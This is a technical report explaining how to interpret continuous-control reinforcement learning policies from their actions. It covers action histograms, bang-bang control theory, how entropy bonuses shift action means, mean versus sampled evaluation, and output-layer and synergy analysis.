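# Interpreting the Strategies of Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning Policies from Their Action Outputs

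## What does a continuous-control policy put out, and what counts as its strategy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In continuous control, the actions are real numbers, such as the torque on a robot's joint or the activation of a simulated muscle, rather than choices from a fixed set, such as the moves in a board game. Engineers use continuous control mostly for bodies that walk, balance or handle objects. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, for example, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning to a four-legged robot and a dexterous robotic hand.

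Training usually produces a neural network, and its designers do not know in advance how it will solve the task. Its score shows how well it performs but not what method it uses. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated leg with 80 muscles and for a simulated dog, and they conclude in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* that the score alone does not characterise such a controller. The other obvious place to look is the commands that the network sends to the body. To infer a method from those commands, a researcher has to know exactly what they are, because the number that the network computes, the number in the log file and the number that reaches the motor can all differ.

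### A cart on a line

A small example is enough to define the terms. A cart of unit mass sits on a frictionless line, with position x and velocity v. A motor gives it an acceleration u, where |u| ≤ 1. The cart must reach x = 0.

The observation is what the controller receives at each time step, here the pair (x, v). *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning distinguishes it from the state, which is a complete description of the world; an observation may leave things out. For the cart the two are the same, but they would differ if the velocity sensor broke. The action is u. The reward is the number the scoring rule gives at each step. For this task −x² would work, since it penalises distance from the target. The return is the total reward collected in one episode, a single run from start to finish. Training algorithms often use a discounted return, which gives later rewards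 less weight. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) treats the discount as a way to make learning easier and the undiscounted total as the real target.

A policy is the function that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. It need not be a network. For the cart, one line of arithmetic is a perfectly good policy:

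u = −x − 2.5v

The first term pushes the cart towards zero and the second resists its motion. Suppose the cart starts at rest at x = 1. The formula gives −1, a full push to the left. As the cart gathers speed, the second term grows. The two terms cancel after about 0.92 time units, when the cart is still at x ≈ 0.79. From then on the command brakes the cart gently, never exceeding 0.1, and the cart approaches zero without overshooting, following x(t) = (4e^(−t/2) − e^(−2t))/3.

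When the system starts at rest at x = 4, the formula gives −4, but the motor cannot push that hard and delivers −1. Over the first time unit, the formula's value rises from −4 to −1 while the motor's push stays at −1. Someone who recorded only the push during this time would see a constant and miss the formula's dependence on x and v.

### From observation to command

A trained policy for the cart would use a network instead of the formula. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. A network of that shape for the cart has 4,417 weights and biases, compared with the formula's two coefficients.

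Many implementations first rescale the observation by subtracting the average of all observations so far and dividing by their standard deviation. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who trained more than 250,000 agents to compare such design choices, found this step crucial on four of their five simulated bodies. The network therefore receives x measured in standard deviations from its past average, and a researcher who reads the weights has to undo the conversion.

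Each unit in the first hidden layer then takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and bends the result through a nonlinear function, often tanh, the S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The second hidden layer does the same to the outputs of the first. What remains is a list of 64 numbers, the hidden activity h. The final layer is linear:

μ = w · h + b

that is, 64 weights times 64 activities, summed, plus one bias. The result μ is the action mean. A body with more actuators has one such row of weights for each of them, which makes 3 rows for the standard simulated hopper and 17 for the standard humanoid. Nothing in this formula keeps μ between −1 and 1.

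Most continuous-control policies use μ as the centre of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so they also need a standard deviation σ to set its spread. The network can compute σ afresh for each observation, or σ can be a single learned number per actuator that stays the same for all observations. Andrychowicz and colleagues found no clear advantage for either. In both cases, training adjusts an unrestricted number, and a fixed function such as the exponential converts it to a positive σ. Designers also choose the starting value of σ and often set a minimum, which is 0.001 in that study's default settings. The σ in a finished policy therefore depends partly on training and partly on the designer's choices.

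The program now draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian and computes the latent action, z = μ + σε. If μ = −0.8, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.9, then z = −1.25, which is outside the motor's range of −1 to 1. The program can bring z into range by clipping, which replaces anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1, or by applying tanh, which turns −1.25 into −0.85. The bounded result is the executed action. Tanh also changes values already within range, shrinking −0.8 to −0.66, whereas clipping leaves them unchanged. Clipping gives the limits themselves positive probability, while tanh only approaches them.

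A squashed policy samples z from a Gaussian with mean μ and executes tanh(z), so the executed actions are not Gaussian. Because tanh preserves order, tanh(μ) is the median of the executed actions, but it is not generally their average. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) gives the corrected log-probability, which subtracts log(1 − tanh²(z)) for each actuator from the Gaussian log-probability of z.

One practical complication is that simulators often hold one command for several physics steps. He and colleagues' leg model, for example, moves through four steps on each decision. Another is that log files do not always contain the command the body received. He and colleagues point out that Stable-Baselines3, the software library they used to train the leg, clips only the copy of the action sent to the environment and stores the unclipped one. This was harmless in their set-up because the action was clipped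 at ±10 before passing through a tanh, so clipping changed the executed activation by at most about two billionths. With a plain clip at ±1, however, the stored value might be −4 when the executed one was −1.

### Three algorithms and their outputs

A policy's outputs depend on its training algorithm, and three common algorithms are relevant throughout this report. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) improves a policy in small steps, using data that the current policy has just collected. Its network typically outputs only the mean of the action distribution. The standard deviations are separate learned numbers, one per actuator. Clipping usually keeps actions within their limits, though some implementations use tanh. Researchers run trained PPO policies both with and without sampling noise. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept sampling on when they scored theirs, while the PPO policies compared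 in *Soft Actor-Critic* ran without noise.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) outputs both a mean and a dispersion for each observation and squashes the sampled action with tanh. Its training objective adds an entropy bonus to the reward at every step. Entropy measures how spread out the action distribution is, so SAC policies are random partly because training rewards randomness. In the later version by Haarnoja and colleagues, training automatically adjusts the weight on the bonus so that the average entropy meets a preset target. For evaluation, SAC's developers use the mean instead of sampling, which generally earned a higher return in their test on a simulated four-legged "ant". They add that the mean is not in general the action that maximises return, because training also rewards entropy.

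In twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), the policy network maps each observation to a single action rather than a distribution, with a tanh at the end. As *HypEMBER* (2026) explains, training adjusts this deterministic policy to raise the value that a second network, the critic, estimates for its actions. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, the training program added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action after an initial purely exploratory phase, and evaluation ran without noise. A spread in logged TD3 training actions at one observation therefore comes from noise added outside the network and is not evidence about the network itself.

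A statement such as "the policy's actions are noisy" is incomplete without the algorithm used to train the policy and whether its actions were sampled. It is safest to report μ, σ and the executed actions separately.

Some recent robot models do not output a mean and variance for each action. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) studies two large models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which output discrete "action tokens" that a decoder turns into motor commands. These models still give a probability for each token. Models with a diffusion or flow-matching action head provide only samples. The head starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into an action or a short run of actions. A researcher can draw many samples, but cannot read a simple mean and variance from the output. Averaging the samples can also mislead,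 because if half of them steer left around a post and half steer right, the average steers into the post.

### What counts as a strategy

Anyone can see what a policy will make the body do by giving it an observation and looking at the output, but this doesn't explain the behavior. For the purposes of interpretation, a strategy is a compact rule that predicts what the policy does across situations, including ones not yet observed.

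The definition excludes a table of every observation and action from a thousand episodes, because the table reproduces those episodes perfectly but doesn't predict the next one. It also excludes the full list of 4,417 network parameters, because nobody can read them as a rule, even though they do predict the next episode. "Push towards zero, and brake in proportion to speed" satisfies both halves of the definition because it is short and makes predictions about cases that nobody has tried.

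That commitment makes a proposed strategy testable. Suppose someone describes the cart's controller with a different rule, "always push towards zero". If the cart starts at rest at x = 1, this rule correctly predicts the direction of every command for the first 0.92 time units, but fails when the controller begins to brake. A cart that followed the rule at full strength would swing between 1 and −1 for ever. A researcher who saw only the opening of each episode could not tell the rule from the formula, however many episodes they watched. The controller's command at x = 0.5, v = −0.4 would be enough to distinguish them, because the formula gives +0.5, a push to the right, and the rule gives a push to the left.

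Under this definition, a strategy doesn't have to be clever or learned through training. An untrained network may also have one, such as "output roughly 0.02 regardless of the observation".

### Four claims about a pattern

A researcher who finds a pattern in a policy's outputs can make several different claims about it. The weakest is that the pattern exists, for instance that most commands lie close to a limit, or that the command falls as x rises. This claim rests on measurement, so the researcher has to say which observations were used, whether the numbers are latent or executed actions, and whether the actions were sampled. If the researcher calls the pattern a strategy, it must also predict actions in episodes that weren't used to find it.

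The claim that the pattern came from training needs separate evidence. A network already has some input–output behaviour before training, when its weights are random, and some design choices, such as very small initial weights in the output layer, strongly shape that behaviour. Testing the claim requires repeating the measurement on untrained networks of the same architecture, over several random initialisations. Settings that fix part of the output by hand, such as the floor under σ, may also produce the pattern.

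Even a pattern that passes this test may have little effect on the behaviour. Imagine a trained cart policy whose commands flicker rapidly around a slowly changing value. Training may well have produced the flicker, but the cart's mass smooths it out, and the cart would travel almost the same path without it. To claim that a pattern produces the behaviour, a researcher has to change the pattern, leave the rest of the policy alone, and see whether the body moves differently. Häon and colleagues found readable concepts inside their robot models, but they state that this does not prove a causal link to what the robot does, and that if there is one, altering the concepts should alter the behaviour.

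The strongest claim is that the policy pursues a goal. OpenAI remarks that people often say a policy "is trying to maximize reward", because the policy is in effect the agent's brain. This is harmless as shorthand, but it isn't evidence of a goal. "It wants to be at zero" predicts the cart's destination very well, even though the policy is just two multiplications and a sum. If someone moves the target to x = 3, the cart will follow only if its sensor measures x from the target rather than from a fixed point on the track, so following the target would be evidence about the sensor, not about a goal. Support for a goal would have to come from situations where a goal and a fixed response predict different actions, such as when the usual route is blocked but another is open, and the policy's actions would have to match the goal's predictions across many of them.

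## What does the distribution of a policy's actions reveal?

A researcher can build an action histogram by running the policy for some episodes, dividing each actuator's range into bins, and counting the executed actions in each bin. In many trained policies, the actions cluster in the two outermost bins, as if each actuator were an on-off switch. This is surprising because most policies sample from a bell curve, which one might expect to produce many moderate commands and a few strong ones.

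This pile-up sometimes reflects a strategy of using full force because it works best for the task. A theorem from control theory gives the conditions under which it does. But the pile-up can also come from the way a training program rewards randomness, and the histogram looks much the same in both cases.

### Making the histogram

A histogram of a policy's actions depends on whether it is made from latent or executed actions. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a tanh policy steers a simulated underwater robot. Latent actions of 2 and 4 would be far apart in a histogram, but tanh maps them to thruster commands of 0.964 and 0.999, which both fall in the last bin.

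Bin width also affects how many commands appear to be at the actuator's limits. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) used 11 bins per actuator and pooled 1,000 time steps. With 11 equal bins from −1 to 1, the outermost bins start at about ±0.82, so a command of 0.83 counts the same as a command of 1. A controller that picked commands uniformly at random would put 18% of them in those two bins.

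Near-boundary occupancy is the share of executed actions within a stated margin of a limit. It needs no bins, but its value depends on how the margin is defined. He and colleagues measured it for a version of their simulated leg with 14 motors instead of muscles. About 9.5% of commands lay within 0.05 of a limit. With the margin set at 5% of the motor's range (0.1, since the range runs from −1 to 1), the figure was 10.12%. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a policy whose commands cluster just inside the limits.

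### When full force is optimal

A bang-bang controller uses only the extreme values of each actuator. Control engineers knew long before deep reinforcement learning that such controllers are optimal for some tasks. The standard proof uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem about the commands that maximise total reward over time.

Suppose the state s of a body changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)u. Here f(s) is how the state would drift without any command, and g(s) is how strongly the command u moves it. The command must stay between −1 and 1. The controller collects a reward r(s) for being in good states and pays a cost c(u) for its commands, and it should maximise the total of r(s) − c(u) over the episode. The principle introduces a further quantity p, the costate, which measures how much a small change in the state would add to the reward still to come. It then combines everything into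 one expression, the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(u) + p · (f(s) + g(s)u)

At every moment, an optimal command must make H as large as possible, given the current s and p. Only two terms contain u, so the problem at each moment reduces to maximising

φu − c(u), where φ = p · g(s).

The number φ is the value of a unit of push at that moment. For the cart, it is the value of a little extra velocity to the right, so φ is negative when the cart is at rest to the right of its target.

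With no cost on commands, the controller maximizes φu, a straight line in u whose maximum over an interval is at one end. The best command is therefore 1 whenever φ is positive and −1 whenever φ is negative, however small φ is. With an absolute cost, c(u) = |u|, a push of size |u| gains at most |φ||u| and incurs a cost of |u|. Pushing is worthwhile only if |φ| exceeds 1, and then full strength is best. The optimal controller therefore uses −1, 0 and 1, a pattern known as bang-off-bang. Stanford ASL's *Lecture 5* (2026), a set of course slides, gives the general version, in which the cost has a weight and the threshold for pushing equals that weight. With a squared cost, c(u) = u², the controller maximizes φu − u², a parabola that peaks at u = φ/2. The best command is φ/2 if the actuator can deliver it, and the nearer limit otherwise.

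| Cost of a command | Best command if φ = 0.6 | if φ = 1.4 | if φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| absolute, \|u\| | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| squared, u² | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Only the squared cost makes the command grow gradually with the value of pushing, and the command still reaches its limit when pushing is valuable enough.

Suppose the cart's reward is −1 per second until it comes to rest at x = 0, so the best controller is the fastest one. Liberzon (2011), in a draft of his textbook on optimal control, shows that the costate for position is constant, so φ, the costate for velocity, is linear in time and crosses zero at most once. The fastest controller therefore always pushes at full force and switches direction at most once. Romano and Curti (2019), in *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator*, show that from rest at x₀, the push in each direction lasts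 √|x₀| seconds. From x = 1, the cart needs a push of −1 for one second and then +1 for one second. It arrives after two seconds, when a cart following u = −x − 2.5v is still at x ≈ 0.48.

The argument doesn't determine the command when φ is zero, because H then no longer depends on it. This doesn't matter if φ only passes through zero, but φ can also stay there for a while. In an example from Liberzon, it stays at zero throughout. The state consists of x₁, which changes at the rate x₂² − 1, and x₂, which changes at the rate of the command u. The task is to bring x₁ from 1 to 0 as fast as possible, with x₂ equal to 0 at the start and end. Moving x₂ away from zero slows the decrease in x₁, so the fastest command is 0 throughout. A task that doesn't penalise actions therefore often favours extreme commands, but not always.

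### Gaussian policies that act like switches

Seyde and colleagues asked in 2021 whether this theory explains what trained networks do. They used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks. Most of the tasks they chose, such as running with a "cheetah" or spinning an object with a finger, have no action penalty. Two others, swinging up a cartpole and walking with a humanoid, have a penalty on the squared action.

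The histograms came from Gaussian policies trained with maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), an algorithm that repeatedly uses a critic's estimates to compute a better action distribution and then fits the policy network to it. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the policies mostly used commands near the limits, even though a Gaussian policy can also produce moderate ones. On the cartpole task, which uses a pole hinged to a cart, the policy swung the pole up with near-extreme pushes and then held it upright with pushes near zero. This fits the squared-cost rule if pushing helps a lot during the swing and little at the top. A histogram of the whole episode mixes these two phases, so a reader who saw only the histogram might think the policy chooses at random between strong and weak pushes.

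To test whether the moderate commands mattered, Seyde and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian with a Bernoulli distribution, which chooses either −1 or 1 for each actuator. They trained these policies with PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world from images. On most tasks, the Bernoulli policies earned about as much reward as the Gaussian ones. They did worse when the reward penalized large actions, because a controller without small commands keeps incurring the penalty after the pole is upright. They also did worse on the cartpole tasks with SAC and on the finger task with DreamerV2.

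Exploration could also explain the comparable returns. A policy that always pushes hard covers more ground during training and may find rewards sooner, which could make up for a cruder final controller. Seyde and colleagues removed most of the exploration with a cloning test, in which two student policies learned to reproduce a trained Gaussian policy's actions in the situations the students encountered. One student was also Gaussian. The other could use only extreme actions, so the researchers first converted the teacher's actions to extremes. The two students performed similarly on every task except the humanoid, where the restricted student did worse. In the humanoid's action histograms, the preference for extremes also varied across actuators and training runs.

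The cloning result is good evidence that the moderate commands contributed little to the return on most of these tasks, but weaker evidence about what the teachers were doing. A student that alternates quickly between −1 and 1 can approximate a gentle push, because a body with enough inertia responds mainly to the average command. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the simulated bodies smooth out the switching in this way.

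They also tested how changing the reward affected the actions. Penalizing large commands and abrupt changes made the quadruped's action means smaller and smoother, as expected from theory, but lowered its return under the original reward. When they combined an action penalty with rewards that were hard to find, the Gaussian policies learned to save effort and ended with a return of about zero. An action histogram that peaks at zero may therefore come from a controller that performs the task gently or from one that never learned the task.

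### Extreme means or wide noise?

The 2021 experiments show that extreme actions are often good enough, but not why a Gaussian policy ends up with them. The optimality argument is only one possible explanation. He and colleagues studied this question in August 2026 with their 80-muscle leg, which has to walk in step with a motion-capture recording. Each muscle accepts a command between 0 and 1. The team first trained a PPO policy that clips its latent actions to that range, and 89.07% of its executed actions fell within 0.05 of a limit.

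The first explanations considered were physical. Simulated muscles respond to commands with a delay, and they activate and relax at different speeds, so a policy might need to switch them fully on and off. But occupancy was still 87.38% when the commands bypassed the delay and 88.73% when the two speeds were equal. Walking with this leg evidently doesn't require on-off commands, because a policy that used a Beta distribution, which lies entirely between 0 and 1, had an occupancy of only 15.28% and earned an average return of 13,698, compared with 12,389 for the clipped Gaussian.

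A Gaussian policy can reach the limits in two ways. Its mean can lie near or beyond a limit, or its dispersion can be so wide that samples often overshoot even when the mean is central. The difference matters for interpretation because the mean varies with the observation, while the dispersion in these policies is a fixed number per muscle. To separate the two effects, He et al. took the situations that the trained policy had visited and recalculated the occupancy. It was 83.83% with the noise removed, and 77.51% with the noise kept but every mean moved to the centre of the range.

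These figures add up to far more than 89.07% because they are not shares of it. Either factor alone would have produced most of the pile-up. Of the means, 82.12% lay outside the range from 0 to 1, so the controller would still mostly use the extremes with the noise switched off.

For example, a policy controlling one actuator might have latent actions with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which it squashes with tanh into commands between −1 and 1. If a command counts as "near a limit" when its magnitude is at least 0.9, the corresponding latent action has a magnitude of at least 1.472.

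- With both ingredients, a sample has to land 0.472 above the mean, or 0.94 standard deviations. This happens about 17% of the time. The lower limit is almost five standard deviations away and adds practically nothing.
- With the mean only, the command is always tanh(1) = 0.76, so occupancy is 0%.
- With the dispersion only, the mean is 0 and a sample has to land 2.94 standard deviations away on either side, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

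Here neither factor has much effect alone, and the 17% comes from their combination. For the leg policy, either factor would nearly suffice by itself. A histogram of executed actions can't distinguish these cases, but anyone who has μ and σ for the visited observations can do so with a few lines of code.

### How an entropy bonus moves the actions

The means could have drifted outwards because the task rewarded it. He and colleagues suspected the training objective instead, and in particular the entropy bonus that many PPO programs add to keep a policy exploring. Such programs commonly compute the entropy of the latent Gaussian, before clipping or squashing. For each actuator that entropy is

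log σ + ½ log(2πe),

which doesn't contain μ. The bonus is the same whether the mean sits in the middle of the range or far beyond a limit, so it exerts no direct pull on the mean. Its pull on the dispersion never lets up: each unit of log σ adds one unit of entropy, however large σ already is.

The spread of the executed actions depends on the latent mean as well as the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 0, tanh maps latent actions within one standard deviation of the mean to commands between −0.46 and 0.46. With a mean of 3, it maps them to commands between 0.987 and 0.998, a range about eighty times narrower. The latent entropy is the same in both cases, but the second policy hardly explores.

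A program can account for this by measuring entropy after squashing. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) describes the entropy of a bounded policy as the Gaussian's entropy minus a correction that is never negative. For tanh, squashing changes the entropy by the average of log(1 − tanh²(z)) over the sampled latent actions z. The slope of that logarithm with respect to z is −2 tanh(z), and moving the mean moves every sample by the same amount, so the slope of the executed-action entropy with respect to the mean is −2 times the average of tanh(z). This slope has the opposite sign to the mean, so raising the entropy always pulls the mean towards the centre. The entropy bonus also begins to favour a smaller σ beyond some point, because more latent noise then only crowds the commands at the two limits.

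He and colleagues tested the difference by training three versions of a tanh policy for the leg, with three random seeds each and about 145 million steps per run. One received a bonus for latent entropy, one received no entropy bonus, and one received a bonus for executed-action entropy. The sampling rule and the rest of PPO stayed the same. All figures in the table are averages over the three seeds.

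| Entropy bonus | Near a limit | Mean only | Dispersion only | Return with sampling | Return with the mean action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| latent | 71.42% | 60.72% | 51.80% | 13,829 | 899 |
| none | 29.76% | 25.67% | 1.53% | 16,011 | 9,154 |
| executed-action | 18.83% | 11.62% | 2.43% | 15,539 | 5,001 |

The task and the body were the same in all three rows, but changing one term of the objective reduced occupancy at the action limits from 71% to 19%. The policies that spent the most time at the limits also earned the least reward. An interpreter who saw only the first policy's histogram and concluded that walking requires on-off muscle control would have mistaken an effect of the training objective for a strategy suited to the task.

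The row without a bonus shows why the split is useful. Its noise is narrow, but 30% of its actions still lie near a limit, almost entirely because its means do.

The first row is still puzzling because the latent bonus doesn't act on the mean, yet the means under it lie much further out than they do with no bonus. He and colleagues found only a weak and uneven outward tendency in the rest of PPO's objective. A plausible reason is that noise makes a central mean ineffective, though their experiments don't isolate this effect. Under the latent bonus, σ was about 2.4, so a mean of 1 produces a positive latent action only 66% of the time. To keep a muscle reliably on, a policy has to put the mean much further out.

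The same ordering appeared when He and colleagues used a separate PPO program to repeat the experiment with their simulated dog, which has 38 actuators and must stand up. Occupancy was 45.57% with the latent bonus, 23.64% with no bonus and 5.26% with the executed-action bonus. Because each policy visits different situations, they also scored all the policies on a shared pool of situations. Counting only the means, the figures there were 39.69%, 26.99% and 4.47%. The ordering also held on both bodies for margins between 1% and 10% of the range. However, the executed-action bonus gave the highest return with the dog, while using no bonus gave the highest return with the leg, so the entropy term's effect on performance was not consistent, although its effect on where the actions went was.

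Penalizing the mean directly can keep means central, as can measuring entropy after squashing. He and colleagues trained further dog policies with such a penalty and no entropy bonus. Mean-only occupancy fell to 0.09% with a penalty on tanh²(μ) and to 1.60% with one on μ², compared with 1.91% for the executed-action bonus. The μ² policies had means distributed almost exactly like those under the executed-action bonus, but their σ was only about 55% as large and they scored 465 rather than 594. So even the full distribution of means leaves out a good deal about a policy. The comparison doesn't establish that the extra noise caused the better score, because the two objectives shaped the whole course of training.

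Both bodies exist only in simulation, and every policy compared used PPO with a σ that doesn't depend on the observation. The inward pull may not carry over to other algorithms. SAC already measures entropy after squashing, but *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) describes an outward tendency in SAC-style training, which reuses old data. The entropy term can outweigh the critic's estimate of an action's value and make actions near the limits look best.

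### The mean action is a different policy

The last column of the table shows that a policy's mean action can perform far worse than its sampled actions, so reading only the mean can mislead. Under the latent bonus, the leg policy earned 13,829 when it sampled its actions. When He and colleagues ran the same network with the noise off, so that it always executed its mean action, it earned 899. Perfect tracking earns 17 points per step, so a perfect walker would earn 899 in about 53 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The other two versions also scored much lower with the noise off.

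*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) reports that practitioners commonly learn a stochastic policy but deploy only its deterministic version, because stochastic controllers are harder to trust and trace. For the leg, μ alone describes a controller that can barely walk, so the natural reading of μ as the network's real strategy and σ as added noise would be misleading.

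The squashing may be part of the explanation. With σ = 2.4 and a mean of 1 for one muscle, the mean action is a command of 0.88 on the muscle's scale from 0 to 1. The sampled commands jump between the two ends of the scale and average about 0.65. A muscle that responds slowly follows something closer to the average, so the mean action makes it pull considerably harder than it did in training. The leg then reaches positions that the sampled policy rarely visited, where the network has had little training. He and colleagues didn't test this, and extreme means alone can't be the cause. Their dog policies under the latent bonus also had extreme means, but they earned slightly more with the mean action than with sampled actions, 496 compared with 471.

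*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) makes the same distinction for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions in video games. Sampling evaluates the policy that training produced. Always taking the most probable action evaluates a different policy derived from it, and the two coincide only when the distribution is sharply peaked. The paper also warns that evaluation software labeled deterministic may still sample at every step, so researchers have to check the code. For a continuous policy, it is safest to compare the returns from sampled actions and from mean actions before interpreting the mean. If the returns are close, the mean at least describes a controller that does the task.

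### What a histogram leaves out

A histogram also discards the observation paired with each action. If half the commands are −1 and half are 1, the controller could be reacting precisely to its position and speed, or choosing between the two at random. Some of the clustering near the limits may even predate training, since a tanh policy with a mean of 0 and a σ still at a starting value of 1 puts about 14% of its commands within 5% of a limit.

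The histogram also doesn't separate the useful part of an episode from what follows it. The course notes *Time-optimal control* simulate the fastest controller for the cart from x = 1 with an initial velocity of 1. In theory, the controller switches once, at about 2.2 seconds, and the cart arrives at about 3.4 seconds. In the simulation, the cart reaches its target, but tiny numerical errors then keep moving it away, and the controller switches rapidly between −1 and 1, a behaviour called chattering. If the log continues for another minute, nearly all the counts come from chattering after the cart has arrived.

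Even without chatter or randomness, the order of the commands can determine whether a policy succeeds. Suppose the cart starts at rest at x = 1 and its target is x = 0. A push of −1 for one second takes it to x = 0.5, moving left at speed 1, and a push of +1 for the next second brings it to rest at the target. If the two pushes are swapped, the cart reaches x = 1.5, moving right at speed 1, and then comes to rest at x = 2, twice as far from the target as it started. Both runs have the same action histogram, with half the commands at each limit.

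## What can be read from the output layer and from the policy's sensitivity to its inputs?

Two controllers with identical action histograms can respond to the same observation in opposite ways. The response depends on the network's weights, and those in the final layer are the easiest to read first because every command passes through that layer.

### Reading the final layer

With sampling noise left out, a policy's executed action is

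a = f(Wh + b)

where h is again the hidden activity, W and b collect the weights and biases of all the actuators, and f is the clip or tanh.

The bias is the latent command when all hidden activities are zero, so it approximates the policy's default command only if those activities average about zero. Many policies use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0, so their average activity is usually well above zero. A better estimate of the default is Wh̄ + b, where h̄ is the average hidden activity over the situations the policy visits. If an actuator has a bias of 0.3 and the hidden units contribute −0.3 on average, its default is no push. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) used a common PPO set-up in which the biases start at zero and the output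 weights start very small. Default commands then start close to zero, so a large default in the finished policy must have arisen during training.

Actuators with similar rows in W receive similar commands, so the rows show which actuators the network can drive together. Singular value decomposition finds these groups systematically. It splits W into pairs of patterns, one across the hidden units and one across the actuators, each pair with a strength called its singular value. When the hidden activity follows a pair's hidden-unit pattern, the actuators move in the proportions given by its actuator pattern.

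Suppose a body has two knees and its policy has two hidden units:

left = 3h₁ + 0.2h₂

right = 3h₁ − 0.2h₂

The decomposition gives one pattern in which the knees move together, with strength 4.24, and one in which they move in opposite directions, with strength 0.28. If h₁ has a standard deviation of only 0.02 over the visited situations, while h₂ varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the shared part of the command has a standard deviation of 0.06 and the opposed part has one of 0.2. The two knee commands then have a correlation of about −0.83, although one would expect from the weights alone that the knees bend together.

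An output weight means little without the variance of the hidden unit it multiplies. With ReLUs, the size of a single weight isn't even a property of the function the policy computes, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 gives exactly the same commands. The matrix WCWᵀ, where W is the output weight matrix and C is the covariance of the hidden activities over visited situations, accounts for the variance and is unchanged by this rescaling. It is the covariance of the action means, and its eigenvectors are the patterns in which the action means vary together over those situations.

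Correlating each hidden unit with the command is another common shortcut, but a unit can correlate with the command merely because it shares inputs with the units that produce the command. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, compared these correlations with the effects of setting blocks of units to zero. Their controllers were trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the predecessor of TD3. In the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, zeroing one block of 20 of the 400 units in the first layer made the controller fail, while zeroing most other blocks of that size had little effect. After that failure, the remaining units correlated more strongly with the command than in the working controller.

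### How much of the action depends on the observation?

A policy's commands can vary a lot without responding to anything. For one actuator with latent action z, the averages over visited situations satisfy

average of z² = (average of μ)² + variance of μ + average of σ²

The first term is the constant part of the command, the second depends on the observation, and the third is sampling noise. Suppose μ averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and σ is 0.3. The terms are then 0.36, 0.01 and 0.09. The logged commands have a standard deviation of about 0.32, but only a tenth of their variance comes from the observation. The same split works for executed actions if the average executed action at each observation replaces μ.

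The middle term doesn't separate feedback from timing. Many walking policies receive a clock signal that marks the phase of the gait, and a policy that used only this signal would still show a large observation-dependent variance.

The split also depends on which part of an episode the log covers. When the cart follows u = −x − 2.5v from rest at x = 1, its average squared command is 0.02 over the first 10 time units and 0.002 over the first 100. The controller is equally responsive throughout, but the cart spends most of the longer log sitting at the target. The constant part is almost zero in both logs because any trip that starts and ends at rest needs pushes that cancel out, whatever the controller.

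### Actuators that move together

For a body with dozens of actuators, researchers usually look for coordination in the recorded actions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combination of actuators that accounts for the most variance, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Applied to the latent means, PCA gives the eigenvectors of WCWᵀ. If a few combinations account for most of the variance, researchers often call them synergies, a term from the study of muscles. Muscle activations can't be negative, so some studies use non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds the activations from non-negative components. *MyoDex* (2023) did this for a simulated hand and counted synergies from two tasks as similar if their cosine similarity was above 0.8.

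In *SAR*, Berg, Caggiano and Kumar (2023) trained SAC policies for a simulated hand with 39 muscles and a pair of legs with 80. They recorded the muscle activations and applied PCA, then independent component analysis, to find combinations of muscles that vary independently. On both bodies, 20 components explained over 80% of the variance. If all the muscles had varied independently and equally, 20 components would have explained 51% for the hand and 25% for the legs, so the result is more striking for the legs.

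Berg and colleagues then trained new policies to issue commands through these components. The legs walked 11.7 metres on average, compared with 0.8 metres for a policy that controlled each muscle separately and had the same total amount of training. The synergies were therefore useful, but they didn't summarise a walking strategy, because the policy that supplied the leg synergies had trained for only 1.5 million steps and hadn't learned any meaningful walking.

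Trained policies don't always have such a compact structure. *Discovering Synergies for Robot Manipulation with Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied PCA to the actions of robot-hand policies that had learned their tasks independently. Three components explained 41.5% of the variance, four explained 50.8% and six explained 62.8%.

Designers sometimes build synergies into a policy. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) restricts its policies to combinations based on human muscle recordings, so finding those combinations in the policies' output would not be evidence that the policies learned them. According to *Evolving the Complete Muscle* (2026), a method called Lattice adds noise to a policy's internal state to make actuators vary together, while another, DynSyn, derives its muscle groups by randomly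 perturbing the body.

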